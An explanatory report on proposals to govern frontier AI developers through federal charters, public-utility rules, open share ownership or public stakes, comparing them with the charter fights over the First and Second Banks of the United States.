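# Federal charters and public-utility regulation for developers of advanced AI

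## What federal charters and public-utility regulation are

A federal charter is a grant by Congress or a federal agency that creates a corporation, or permits one to operate, on stated conditions. Public-utility regulation imposes duties such as fair prices, equal access and reliable service on firms that provide essential services. American governments have used these instruments on banks, railroads, telephone companies and power companies, in some cases for more than two centuries. Some lawmakers and legal scholars now want to use them on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One such company, OpenAI, has the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The proposals stem from doubt about whether ordinary company law can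 hold a firm to a promise like that once it has strong financial incentives to break it.

### How American companies come into being

American companies normally incorporate under state law. The founders form a corporation by filing a short certificate with a state office and paying a fee. They may choose any state, regardless of where they do business, and that state's law then governs relations among directors, managers and shareholders. Large companies usually choose Delaware, which has a specialised business court and a large body of precedent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are both Delaware corporations with headquarters in San Francisco.

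Delaware requires little in exchange. A certificate may state the company's purpose as any lawful business, the corporation has no end date unless the founders write one in, and the shareholders elect the board. Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation, whose certificate names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects (Frazier 2025, *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

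Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was far above what advisers thought the company was worth. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), thinks the directors would therefore have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum. The public benefit form is meant to give directors a lawful way to refuse. Its weakness is enforcement. If a stand-alone public benefit corporation grossly disregards its mission, only its shareholders have any recourse, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), written by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

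Federal incorporation is rare by comparison. *Congressional or Federal Charters*, by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), defines a charter narrowly, as a federal statute that establishes a corporation, and dates the practice to 1791. There is no general federal incorporation law that lets people form a company by filing papers. Congress writes a separate act for each government corporation, and CRS's *Federal Government Corporations* notes that the resulting structures vary widely. National banks come closest to routine federal incorporation. Ricks and Menand (2021), in *Federal Corporate Law and the Business of Banking*, counted around 1,200 of them, with $13 trillion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, charters these banks, and they are the only profit-seeking businesses chartered by a federal agency.

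A charter can contain terms that a Delaware certificate of incorporation normally lacks. It can set a purpose chosen by someone other than the shareholders. Ricks and Menand argue that Congress wrote the National Bank Act to recruit private companies for the public job of expanding the money supply, and that the banks' privileges came with that job. A charter can also limit a company's activities. A Delaware company may do anything lawful, but a chartered company may do only what its charter grants, and courts resolve doubts about the grant against the company. Ricks and Menand use that rule to argue that the Comptroller lacks authority to give national bank charters to firms that take no deposits.

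Charters can also reserve seats on the board for public appointees. Comsat, the satellite company that Congress created in 1962, had three directors whom the president appointed. The charter of the first Bank of the United States ran for twenty years, after which the bank had to go back to Congress and ask for another. And a charter can provide for its own revocation: a national bank forfeits its franchise if a federal court finds that its directors knowingly broke the National Bank Act. (Delaware's courts can revoke a certificate for abuse too, though they very rarely do.)

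How much of this a charter contains depends on how it is drafted. *Splendid Associations of Favored Individuals*, a study of early American banking, compares two charters. The Bank of North America's 1782 charter imposed few meaningful restrictions. The Bank of the United States's 1791 charter sharply limited the bank's operations, made it accountable to the government and defined many of its internal procedures. Later state charters followed the stricter model. Other charters are mostly an honour. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Chartered Nonprofit Organizations (“Title 36 Corporations”)* counts some 92 chartered nonprofits, including the Girl Scouts. They typically incorporated under state law before asking Congress for a charter, which seldom gave them any governmental attributes. Giving AI developers a federal charter of this kind would change almost nothing.

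### Charters, licences, utility regulation and public ownership

People who argue about AI policy often confuse charters with three other instruments. One is a licence, which is official permission to carry on an activity or release a product. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Unlike a charter, this approval does not affect the company's board, shareholders or purpose.

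Under utility regulation, a company generally keeps its private owners and ordinary board, but a regulator sets the terms on which it deals with customers. In electricity, for example, state public utility commissions often decide on planning and permits for new infrastructure and set the rates that consumers pay (Marketplace, 2025). Under public ownership, the government owns and runs the enterprise itself, as it does with the Postal Service.

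Federal charters, public ownership and utility regulation can be combined in many ways. The Postal Service is publicly owned and has a charter from Congress. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, is a government-sponsored enterprise, a privately owned company that Congress chartered to serve a public purpose. The Bell telephone companies had private owners, state certificates and heavy utility regulation, but no federal charter. Banks have had the fullest mixture. According to Menand and Ricks's *Rebuilding Banking Law*, under New Deal rules a bank could get a charter only where it was consistent with "public convenience and need", the usual standard for utilities, and then had to keep largely to activities that fitted its monetary purpose.

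The distinction between a charter and a licence may not hold in practice. In *Modernizing the Bank Charter*, Zaring surveyed the Comptroller's decisions and concluded that bank chartering now works as an extremely cautious licensing regime that screens applicants for fitness. Zaring doubts that officials could easily use it for more ambitious purposes. This view is at least partly compatible with Ricks and Menand's, since they describe what the statute was for and Zaring describes how the agency applies it. An agency administering an AI charter could likewise end up only screening applicants, even if Congress meant the charter to serve a public purpose.

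A federal charter can be optional or compulsory. Banks, for example, may apply for either a national or a state charter, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption in the Dual Banking System* describes. Companies will accept the burdens of an optional charter only if it offers them enough in return. A compulsory charter avoids that problem but raises harder constitutional questions.

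### The utility toolkit

Utility regulators have relied on five main tools. One is control of entry, which means that a firm needs permission to start up or expand, and usually has to show that the public needs the service. This also protects established firms from rivals. In return, they must serve everybody at a regulated price, and a company with that duty cannot easily survive competitors who take only the most profitable customers.

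The other half of public-utility regulation is price control. A commission approves the firm's prices, commonly by letting it recover its costs plus a set percentage return on the capital it has invested.

Equal access obliges the firm to treat similar customers alike. Vanderbilt Law School describes a proposal to apply this duty to AI models. It would forbid companies that sell outside developers access to a model from discriminating unreasonably among similar users in access, speed, cost or quality. The proposal's case study is the coding agent Windsurf. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to its Claude model after public reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf.

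A duty to serve goes further by requiring the firm to take all customers in its territory who will pay the approved price, and forbidding it to abandon a service without permission. This duty fits AI awkwardly because a developer would need an exception for dangerous customers, and probably another for withdrawing a model that turned out to be unsafe, and somebody would have to decide when the exceptions applied.

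Structural separation forbids a firm in one line of business from owning firms in another. Banks, for example, may not run ordinary commercial businesses, because they could use their control of credit to favour their own. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) see the same danger where one company sells both access to a model and applications built on it. The company could charge outside developers more than its own division pays, give that division the better version early, or copy a successful outside application and fold it into its own product. Separation removes the motive for such conduct, whereas an equal-access rule tries to police it case by case.

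Separation can forfeit real benefits that a company gains from running both businesses. Specialised chips, for instance, may work better when the same firm designs the chips and the models that run on them. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge this but don't decide whether such benefits outweigh the harms of integration, because a company's technical arguments for integration are hard to disentangle from its commercial interest in it. They would leave that judgement to a regulator with expertise and the power to demand technical information.

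### The grounds for treating a business as a utility

Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, describes when American lawmakers and courts have used these tools. They reasoned by analogy from businesses already in the category and never had a mechanical test. At various times the category included blacksmiths, wharves, grain elevators and slaughterhouses, as well as railroads and power companies. Sitaraman compares the resulting category to a family resemblance.

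Industries regulated in these ways tend to supply something that other activities depend on, often something essential. They also tend to sell services rather than goods. A buyer of grain can resell it, but a shipper can't resell rail transport, so a railroad can charge one shipper more than another without the favoured shipper undercutting its price.

Competition in these industries is also usually weak. One cause is natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could, as with water pipes under a street (Sitaraman includes markets that a few firms can supply efficiently). Another cause is network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the largest telephone network attracts new subscribers. A firm can also hold a monopoly over particular customers because switching is expensive, even in a market with several sellers. Sitaraman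 adds businesses that must connect with one another to work, such as postal services across borders. Which parts of the AI industry have these features is disputed.

On Sitaraman's account, utility law was meant to do more than protect consumers from high prices. Governments also wanted to get infrastructure built across the whole country, keep it running, stop ruinous competition, widen access and limit the political power of private owners. Sitaraman does not list protection against catastrophic accidents among these goals. The closest are reliability and quality of service, which concern products that fail to work, whereas the fear about advanced AI is often that it will work very well for the wrong person or towards the wrong end. The economic case for treating AI as a utility could therefore be sound and still leave most safety questions open.

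### How OpenAI and Anthropic are constituted

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary with capped investor returns in 2019, and took its present form on October 28, 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints all of the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special share, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a critical commentary written with Orson Aguilar. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still choose the board. Other shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds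 vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, with the timing undecided, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to oppose that restructuring. Not For Private Gain considers one the most important: directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions on safety and security, where a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. This requirement does not explicitly cover other matters, such as lobbying. The group also worries that the Foundation's directors would largely be overseeing themselves, since at the outset all but one also sat on the company's board. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added the alignment researcher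 Paul Christiano to its board, but he has only a non-voting observer's role at the company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two shares govern the company, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else and lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders divide the remaining votes and can't outvote either holder.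 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would gain full control only after enough founders had left.

A federal charter could replace these arrangements or add to them. Frazier argues that two state attorneys general lack the resources to decide the fate of a company like OpenAI, and proposes replacing state incorporation with a system in which a single authority, such as Congress, approves each developer's corporate structure. A lighter version would keep the Delaware certificates and the special shares, but add federal conditions and let the federal government withdraw permission to operate. OpenAI is already subject to something similar on a smaller scale. Its agreements with the two attorneys general fix its stated purpose and require it to meet regularly with their offices and to give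 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights. Anthropic's safeguards, by contrast, come from its own corporate documents.

### Three tests for the precedents

The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that such commitments are really tested if the public benefit turns out to be costly. The older American institutions are useful because, for many of them, it did. Their legal forms differ a good deal, but the same three tests apply to all of them.

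Mission fidelity is the degree to which an institution keeps pursuing the public purpose it was created for. Judging it means comparing the purpose in the founding statute with what the institution did later, especially when pursuing that purpose meant giving up money or political support.

The test of control is who came to direct the institution in practice. One danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. Another is political direction. The remedies can conflict, because a president who can dismiss officials at will may be able to break an industry's hold on an agency, but may also use the agency against a company that has offended the president. Regulated firms' profits alone do not prove capture. Sitaraman observes that people read utility law both as a curb on monopoly and as a product of capture, partly because the law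 often openly aimed to promote an industry.

Innovation is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody can observe what the same industry would have invented under other rules. The better evidence comes from times when Congress changed the rules, as it did for airlines in 1978, and from firms that operated side by side under different rules. For AI, it is also harder to say what counts as a good result. Slower innovation was plainly a loss in telephones or air travel, but some people who want stricter control of AI developers would consider a slower arrival of dangerous capabilities a success.

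## The proposals to charter AI developers or regulate them as utilities

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress and AI companies proposed many competing plans for regulating AI. On the podcast *Organized Money*, Dayen (2026) described them as ranging from bans on superintelligence to self-regulation like that in banking. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, proposed the plan based on federal charters.

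### The National AI Charter Act framework

Jayapal released the framework, an outline for legislation, on October 1, 2026, but had not introduced a bill as of late November. Its central rule would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. According to the announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), continuous oversight and structural separation are modeled on national bank charters, and testing before release is modeled on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Existing federal, state and local laws would still apply, and breaking them would also violate the charter.

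*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a plan under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, check that all of them complied, and manage the federal testing. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

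The Comptroller of the Currency charters national banks without a vote in Congress, but Jayapal would require the largest AI companies to seek approval from Congress, as the first Bank of the United States had to. The advantage is that elected representatives would decide on companies that may become extremely powerful, and a captured agency could not approve them on its own. But a vote on a single company gives it a reason to lobby every member, and each member a chance to ask for something unrelated in return. The $1 billion threshold is also low. Anthropic raised about eighty times that much in its stock market offering alone, and many start-ups that train no frontier models are worth more than $1 billion. Congress could also close a company by failing to vote, unless the statute allowed the company to keep operating in the meantime.

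Charters would need reapproval every ten years. That is half the term of the first Bank's charter but still very long given the pace of AI development, so the duties between renewals would matter more. Every quarter, executives would have to certify that their company was operating safely and within the rules, and they could face perjury charges if they lied. Companies would also have to look for and prevent systemic risks and dangers to the public. Jayapal's essay for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), adds that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences.

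Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and the company would have to recognise union representation and bargain with its workers. Three directors can demand information and put objections on the record, but on a board of ordinary size they can't block decisions. The effect would therefore depend largely on who chose these three and the other directors. Presumably, the Foundation would keep appointing the other directors at OpenAI, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep electing most of them at Anthropic.

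The separation rules would change the industry far more. A company could own AI infrastructure, meaning chips and cloud computing, or AI systems, but not both. Amazon rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services and also develops its own models, called Nova. When asked on December 1, Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, said the company would have to choose one business and divest the other (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Chartered companies also could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The rules would ban interlocking boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals.

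Google would have the most to lose, since it runs a search engine and a cloud business, designs chips and trains frontier models. Microsoft's roughly 27% stake in OpenAI also looks like a forbidden cross-equity stake. The effect on safety is unclear. A developer without a cloud company among its owners would be free of one source of commercial pressure, but it would have to buy all its computing power from companies that could not invest in it and raise the money from other investors, who might be just as impatient.

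Separately from the charter, developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them, which in effect means a licence for each product. Government officials and certified nonprofits could continue testing systems after release.

Jayapal's essay describes a ban on deploying models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. No developer could meet the last condition as worded, because any model that can write a convincing email can help someone commit fraud. A statute would need to specify how serious the crime and how substantial the help must be for the ban to apply. Approval before release would also come late for a model that the developer was already using internally, where it might write code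 or run experiments for months.

Companies would have to maintain emergency shutdown systems that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. The shutdown would be quick, as intended, but a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on a model. These systems could also do little about open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold.

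The remaining provisions would bar AI companies from using copyrighted works, trade secrets or personal likenesses without authorisation, ban companies from using surveillance of customers to set prices, and fund payments to all Americans by taxing the money that large technology companies make from personal data. Jayapal made the proposal broad deliberately, arguing that lobbyists have stalled regulation by splitting it into single-issue bills and dividing its supporters. That may be right, but a comprehensive bill also unites its opponents. Jayapal's narrower Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which dealt only with conflicts of interest at dominant online platforms, had sponsors from both parties and the approval of the House Judiciary Committee, but did not become law.

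The framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast points out, or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Under a broad definition, a bank that trains its own fraud-detection model might count as an AI company, and its banking business would then violate its charter. A definition based on the computing power used in training, or on what a model can do, could confine the system to frontier AI developers. The $1 billion threshold does not, because it is based on a company's valuation rather than on how dangerous its models are.

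Dayen, who interviewed Jayapal with Laurel Kilgour, calls corporate charters an old but reliable method of regulation. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), by Daniel Castro, describes a possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to curb large technology companies and constrain the pace of AI development. It contrasts this alliance with a coalition of pragmatists from both parties who want to strengthen American leadership in AI and speed up its adoption. Jayapal's framework belongs to the progressive and populist programme, and for the pragmatists its main drawback would be that it delayed useful AI or prevented it altogether. Supporters can reply that under after-the-fact enforcement, AI could do widespread harm before a court heard the first case.

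### Utility rules for chips, clouds and models

Narechania and Sitaraman start with the structure of the industry rather than how any one company is organised. They divide the industry into four layers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a joke is using an application, which draws on a model, which runs on a cloud company's computers, which contain specialised chips.

In their account, the chip layer is the most clearly concentrated. Estimates from 2023 gave Nvidia between 80% and 95% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips Nvidia designs, and only Samsung could manufacture anything similar. The lithography machines needed to make the smallest chips cost up to $200 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing.

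The more complicated model layer includes training data, the models themselves, and the ways outside developers reach them. Developers can download some models from a public hub and alter them. They can use others only by sending requests to the owner's computers through an application programming interface (API), so the owner can cut off their access. Narechania and Sitaraman think an oligopoly controls the technologies that applications depend on. The application layer itself is growing quickly, and new companies constantly enter it.

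For chips, they favour industrial policy, meaning public investment in domestic production. The United States had already begun this investment, and they want both it and government purchasing to encourage competition where feasible. For the layers that other businesses build on, they draw on utility regulation, including separation, equal access, and rules on prices and service. They add interoperability rules, which make competing systems work together so that customers can switch from one cloud or model to another. They would also have the government offer its own computing or models as a public option that private companies would have to compete with, and they discuss user-owned cooperatives.

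Little of this regulation would burden application developers, and its purpose is largely to protect them from the companies they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore reject the usual assumption that regulation slows innovation. They argue that fewer people will build applications if a model's owner can copy the best ones or restrict their access to the model. The argument is plausible for applications, but it applies much less to frontier models, because developers might invest less in them if they had to share access on equal terms.

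They prefer rules made in advance to antitrust lawsuits because lawsuits take years, address one company's conduct at a time, and depend on doctrines that courts have narrowed over four decades. They also reject the objection that AI moves too fast to regulate. They argue that although models change quickly, the layers and the companies that dominate them are fairly stable, and waiting gives those companies time to entrench themselves. Their proposal addresses market concentration and isn't meant to be a complete system of AI governance.

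### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Proponents of utility regulation often argue that AI is a natural monopoly, and Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the characteristics of one. Suppose that developing a model costs *F* and that each unit of use costs *c* to supply. One company can meet a total demand of *Q* for *F* + *cQ*. If *n* companies each develop their own model and divide the customers, the total is *nF* + *cQ*. A single supplier therefore saves (*n* − 1)*F*, the cost of the duplicate models. This saving is most of the bill for water pipes, but its share for AI depends on how large *F* is compared with *cQ*.

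Narechania and Sitaraman cite figures suggesting that training a model may cost little compared with serving it to customers. Meta used about $25 million worth of chips to train an early model, LLaMA-65B. By one estimate, Microsoft would have needed more than 20,000 servers at $200,000 each to offer ChatGPT to every user of its Bing search engine, for a total of at least $4 billion, or 160 times as much. The comparison is rough, since the model behind ChatGPT was larger than Meta's and both figures are years old. But the cost of serving customers grows with the number of customers, no matter how many companies serve them, so where it makes up most of the total cost, several companies can share a market without much waste.

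Competition can still reduce the number of developers, because they don't treat *F* as fixed. They spend more on training to get a better model and take customers from the others, so a larger market may lead to bigger training runs rather than more companies. This would produce a handful of rivals, which is roughly what exists. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models at or near the frontier, and others, including Meta and xAI, have spent heavily to catch up. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. Anyone with enough hardware can run those models, which limits what a frontier developer can charge for abilities that are no longer new.

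Narechania and Sitaraman anticipated the point about open models and were not persuaded by it. They note that openness comes in degrees and that large platforms have used open-source software to entrench themselves. They add that open models also need chips and cloud computing, and so don't reduce the power of the companies that supply those. They are right about chips and cloud computing, but this does little to show that there won't be competition among models.

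The model layer is not a natural monopoly at present, though it may be a natural oligopoly, which Sitaraman also counts as grounds for utility regulation. It could become more concentrated if a developer's own AI speeds up its research, so that a lead of a few months grows instead of eroding, or if businesses that have built their work around one model find it expensive to leave. For now, price control is the hardest tool to justify for models, because dissatisfied customers can usually go elsewhere. The case for equal access and separation requires only that a company have enough power over some customers to abuse it.

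The economic case for utility regulation is strongest for chips and clouds, but the dangerous capabilities are in the models, so utility law is an awkward fit for catastrophic risk. A government could make cloud companies check who is training what on their machines. That might be useful, but it would be a security rule and wouldn't depend on anyone having a monopoly.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

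The philosopher Nick Bostrom would use share ownership to achieve much of what Jayapal wants from a charter. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and people anywhere in the world can buy shares. Each company's home government sets the safety rules and commits not to seize the company.

Bostrom's fullest example is a single listed American company called AGI Corp, which could be an ordinary corporation or a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its founders or shareholders would write or amend its charter to set stricter requirements than large companies usually have, such as more frequent board meetings and resources for internal oversight. This charter would be the company's own founding document, not a federal charter, although Congress could presumably impose similar terms. Foreign governments,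 including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The US government might help AGI Corp get ahead by subsidising it, limiting its competitors' access to chips, and letting it buy competitors without antitrust objections. A version with several companies would not include these favours, and Bostrom takes no position on which version is better.

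There are three reasons for wanting this. Property law is old and well tested, whereas a new institution built for AGI would face its hardest test almost immediately. Influential people who own shares have a personal interest in stopping a government from seizing the company. And a rival state that can buy part of the leading project has somewhat less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom thinks wide ownership might reduce the urgency or scale of China's own AI efforts, but he does not expect China to abandon them in exchange for shares.

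The host government could still block unsafe products, halt the development of more advanced models until they met its standards, and insist on vetting staff. In exchange, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom would back this promise with laws and treaties if possible, and would spread data centres across several countries, where other governments could seize them if the US government broke the promise.

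These two halves are in tension. A government with the power to halt development could destroy most of a company's value without taking any shares, so investors would have to trust that a safety order was really about safety. Data centres abroad would hinder a legitimate shutdown as well as an illegitimate seizure. American law already allows officials to block foreign investments or strip them of voting rights on national security grounds. Officials would have to show restraint in using these powers for a long time to make the offer to rivals credible.

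Bostrom defends the model's fairness by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans, 4.2% of the world's population, shared a nationalised project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for the world's existing stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which would make it more equal than even this idealised national project.

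The result applies better to money than to control. In Bostrom's illustrative share classes, shares that anyone can buy carry one vote each, and shares that founders and other key parties might hold carry 1,000. If the founders' class made up 1% of the stock and ordinary shares the rest, the founders' class would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that voting rights should ideally be widely spread too, but the companies are not moving that way. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to the model by letting the public invest, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

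Bostrom also doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up if AI began to improve very quickly. The company and the government would then have to work unusually closely, for instance through regular meetings with a task force of experts and senior officials, or through government representatives inside the company. The outcome would depend heavily on the judgement of a few people, whatever the charter provided.

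### Public shareholdings and the developers' blueprints

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed changing who owns AI companies, without creating a charter or a utility regulator. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes an excise tax that companies would pay in stock. The Treasury would collect 50% of a company's outstanding equity and immediately pass it to a public fund. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. This group is much wider than the frontier AI developers and would probably include most large cloud companies. The proposal also raises the question of whether Congress can constitutionally take stock in this way.

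Owning half the stock might not give the government control. If the fund received only ordinary shares, the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders and trust could still outvote the fund. But the government would gain a strong interest in profits, because its fund could lose money each time its safety officials delayed a release.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (no connection with the bill's sponsor) favour a different kind of public involvement, a public option for AI. Narechania and Sitaraman note that the pair were among the first to propose this, in a 2023 article that called for AI built by the people. Shares in private companies would bring the government money and perhaps some shareholder votes, while a public model would give it a working system and staff who knew how to build one. A regulator would badly need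 such staff, though keeping the model near the frontier would be very expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own blueprints in 2026, and neither proposes a charter or utility regulation. OpenAI would have an outside body evaluate models but give it no power to block a release. Such a body could still embarrass a developer by publishing a bad result, if customers, insurers or courts paid attention. Anthropic models its proposal on aviation testing. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new aircraft design before it can enter ordinary service, so a faithful copy of that system would include the power to block a release, which OpenAI would not grant.

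### Permission and revocation under the main designs

| Design | Who grants permission | Main conditions | For how long | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act framework, companies worth $1 billion or more | Congress | Separation from infrastructure and platforms, reserved board seats, quarterly certification, federal approval of high-risk systems | Ten years, then reapproval | The federal government could shut down violators, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown |
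| National AI Charter Act framework, smaller companies | National AI Charter Authority | The same | Ten years, then reapproval | The same |
| Utility rules of Narechania and Sitaraman | Nobody | Depending on the layer: separation, equal access, interoperability, regulation of prices and service | As long as the rules stand | No permission to revoke, though a regulator could enforce the duties |
| Open global investment model of Bostrom | Nobody, beyond ordinary incorporation | The host government's safety and security rules, stronger internal governance | No fixed term | The host government could halt products or development but would promise not to nationalise |
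| Senator Sanders's bill | Nobody | Transfer of half the company's equity to a public fund | No fixed term | No permission to revoke |

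## The First and Second Banks of the United States and the fights over renewing their charters

Congress has twice given a national bank a twenty-year charter, and neither charter was renewed. The fights over renewal are the closest American precedent for Jayapal's proposal that the largest AI companies return to Congress for approval every ten years.

### The two banks as designs

Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton planned the first Bank of the United States, and President Washington signed its charter in February 1791. The government subscribed a fifth of the bank's $10 million in capital. According to *Bank of the United States Acts*, private investors paid a quarter of their share in gold and silver coin and could pay the rest in government debt. Selling the stock therefore raised money for the bank and created demand for federal debt.

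According to Cowen's *The First Bank of the United States*, Congress promised to charter no other national bank for twenty years, and the government accepted the bank's notes in payment of taxes. In return, the bank lent to the government, held its deposits, moved them between cities without charge and handled payments on the national debt. The act, reproduced in Mount Vernon's *First Bank of the United States*, lists three purposes: managing the national finances, making it easier for the government to borrow in emergencies, and benefiting trade and industry. The bank could not trade in commodities, and the Philadelphia Fed's *The First Bank of the United States* adds that it needed legislative approval before lending to states or local governments.

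The government was the First Bank's largest stockholder but took no part in management. By the end of 1795 it had borrowed more than $6 million, or 60% of the bank's capital, and the directors demanded that it repay part of the loan. The government's credit was still weak, so the Treasury raised the money by selling its bank shares, the last of them in 1802. The directors were probably right, since lending without limit to one customer is unsound. But the sales left the government with neither shares nor directors, and its main sources of leverage over the bank were its deposits and the charter's expiration date.

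President Madison signed the second bank's charter in April 1816. The bank had $35 million in capital, and the government again took a fifth. This time the president appointed five of the twenty-five directors, subject to Senate confirmation, as Federal Reserve History's *The Second Bank of the United States* explains. Unlike the 1791 act, the new charter named no public purpose, according to EBSCO's *Second Bank of the United States Is Chartered*, so the bank's mission has to be inferred from its duties.

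The Second Bank's duties were much the same as the First Bank's, and included restraining the state banks. State banks issued their own paper notes, which they promised to exchange for gold or silver coin. The national bank received large quantities of these notes from taxpayers and could present them for payment, so a state bank that had printed too many risked running out of coin. The national bank therefore competed with the state banks and, in effect, regulated them. It was also very large, with about 20% of the country's bank capital, lending and circulating notes, according to Economic Historian's *The Second Bank of the United States*.

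### The defeat of 1811

The first bank's renewal came before the House in March 1808, three years before the charter expired. Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin recommended renewal. Madison had argued in 1791 that Congress had no constitutional power to create a bank. As president he considered the matter settled by precedent, but many in his party disagreed.

The state banks, which numbered 88 by 1811, joined Gallatin's political enemies in opposing renewal, according to Chest of Books' *First Bank Of The United States*. Opponents also pointed out that foreigners owned 18,000 of the bank's 25,000 shares, and wrongly concluded that foreigners controlled it. The charter did not let foreigners vote for directors.

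On January 24, 1811, the House defeated the bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate tied 17–17 on February 20, and Vice President George Clinton, an enemy of both Madison and Gallatin, cast the deciding vote against it. The bank was solvent when it closed in March, and it was wound up in an orderly way. Its shareholders eventually received $434 for each $400 share.

The First Bank served its mission well enough to deserve renewal. Cowen writes that it provided a safe currency, supported the government's credit and efficiently handled the payments for the Louisiana Purchase, and that its directors accepted moderate profits for the sake of stability. However, early in 1792 it lent freely and then called in loans so abruptly that it helped cause a securities crash. Cowen finds that the refusal to renew its charter nevertheless had very little to do with banking.

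Congress refused to renew the First Bank's charter in 1811 and soon missed having a national bank. War with Britain began in June 1812, and the government had to borrow without one. In 1814 many state banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver coin. Henry Clay, who had helped to defeat the renewal, supported the Second Bank in 1816.

### The Bank War

The Second Bank began badly, lending too much and then cutting credit sharply as the Panic of 1819 approached. According to the University of Groningen's *Second Bank of the United States (1816-1836)*, it functioned properly only after Nicholas Biddle became its president in 1823. Andrew Jackson, who distrusted banks but had Biddle's vote, won the presidency in 1828.

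Morrison (2015), in *This Means (Bank) War!*, finds that Biddle and Jackson agreed on reforms to the Second Bank that both preferred to a fight. Jackson then came to believe that no reform would stop the bank from growing more powerful, and that it was better to attack it early. Morrison compares Jackson's attack to a preventive war.

In January 1832 Biddle applied for renewal, four years before the charter expired. Clay, who was running for president against Jackson, had encouraged the application, and the bank's supporters expected that Jackson would either sign the bill or lose votes in the election by vetoing it. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 20 and the House 107 to 85. Jackson vetoed it on July 10, and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

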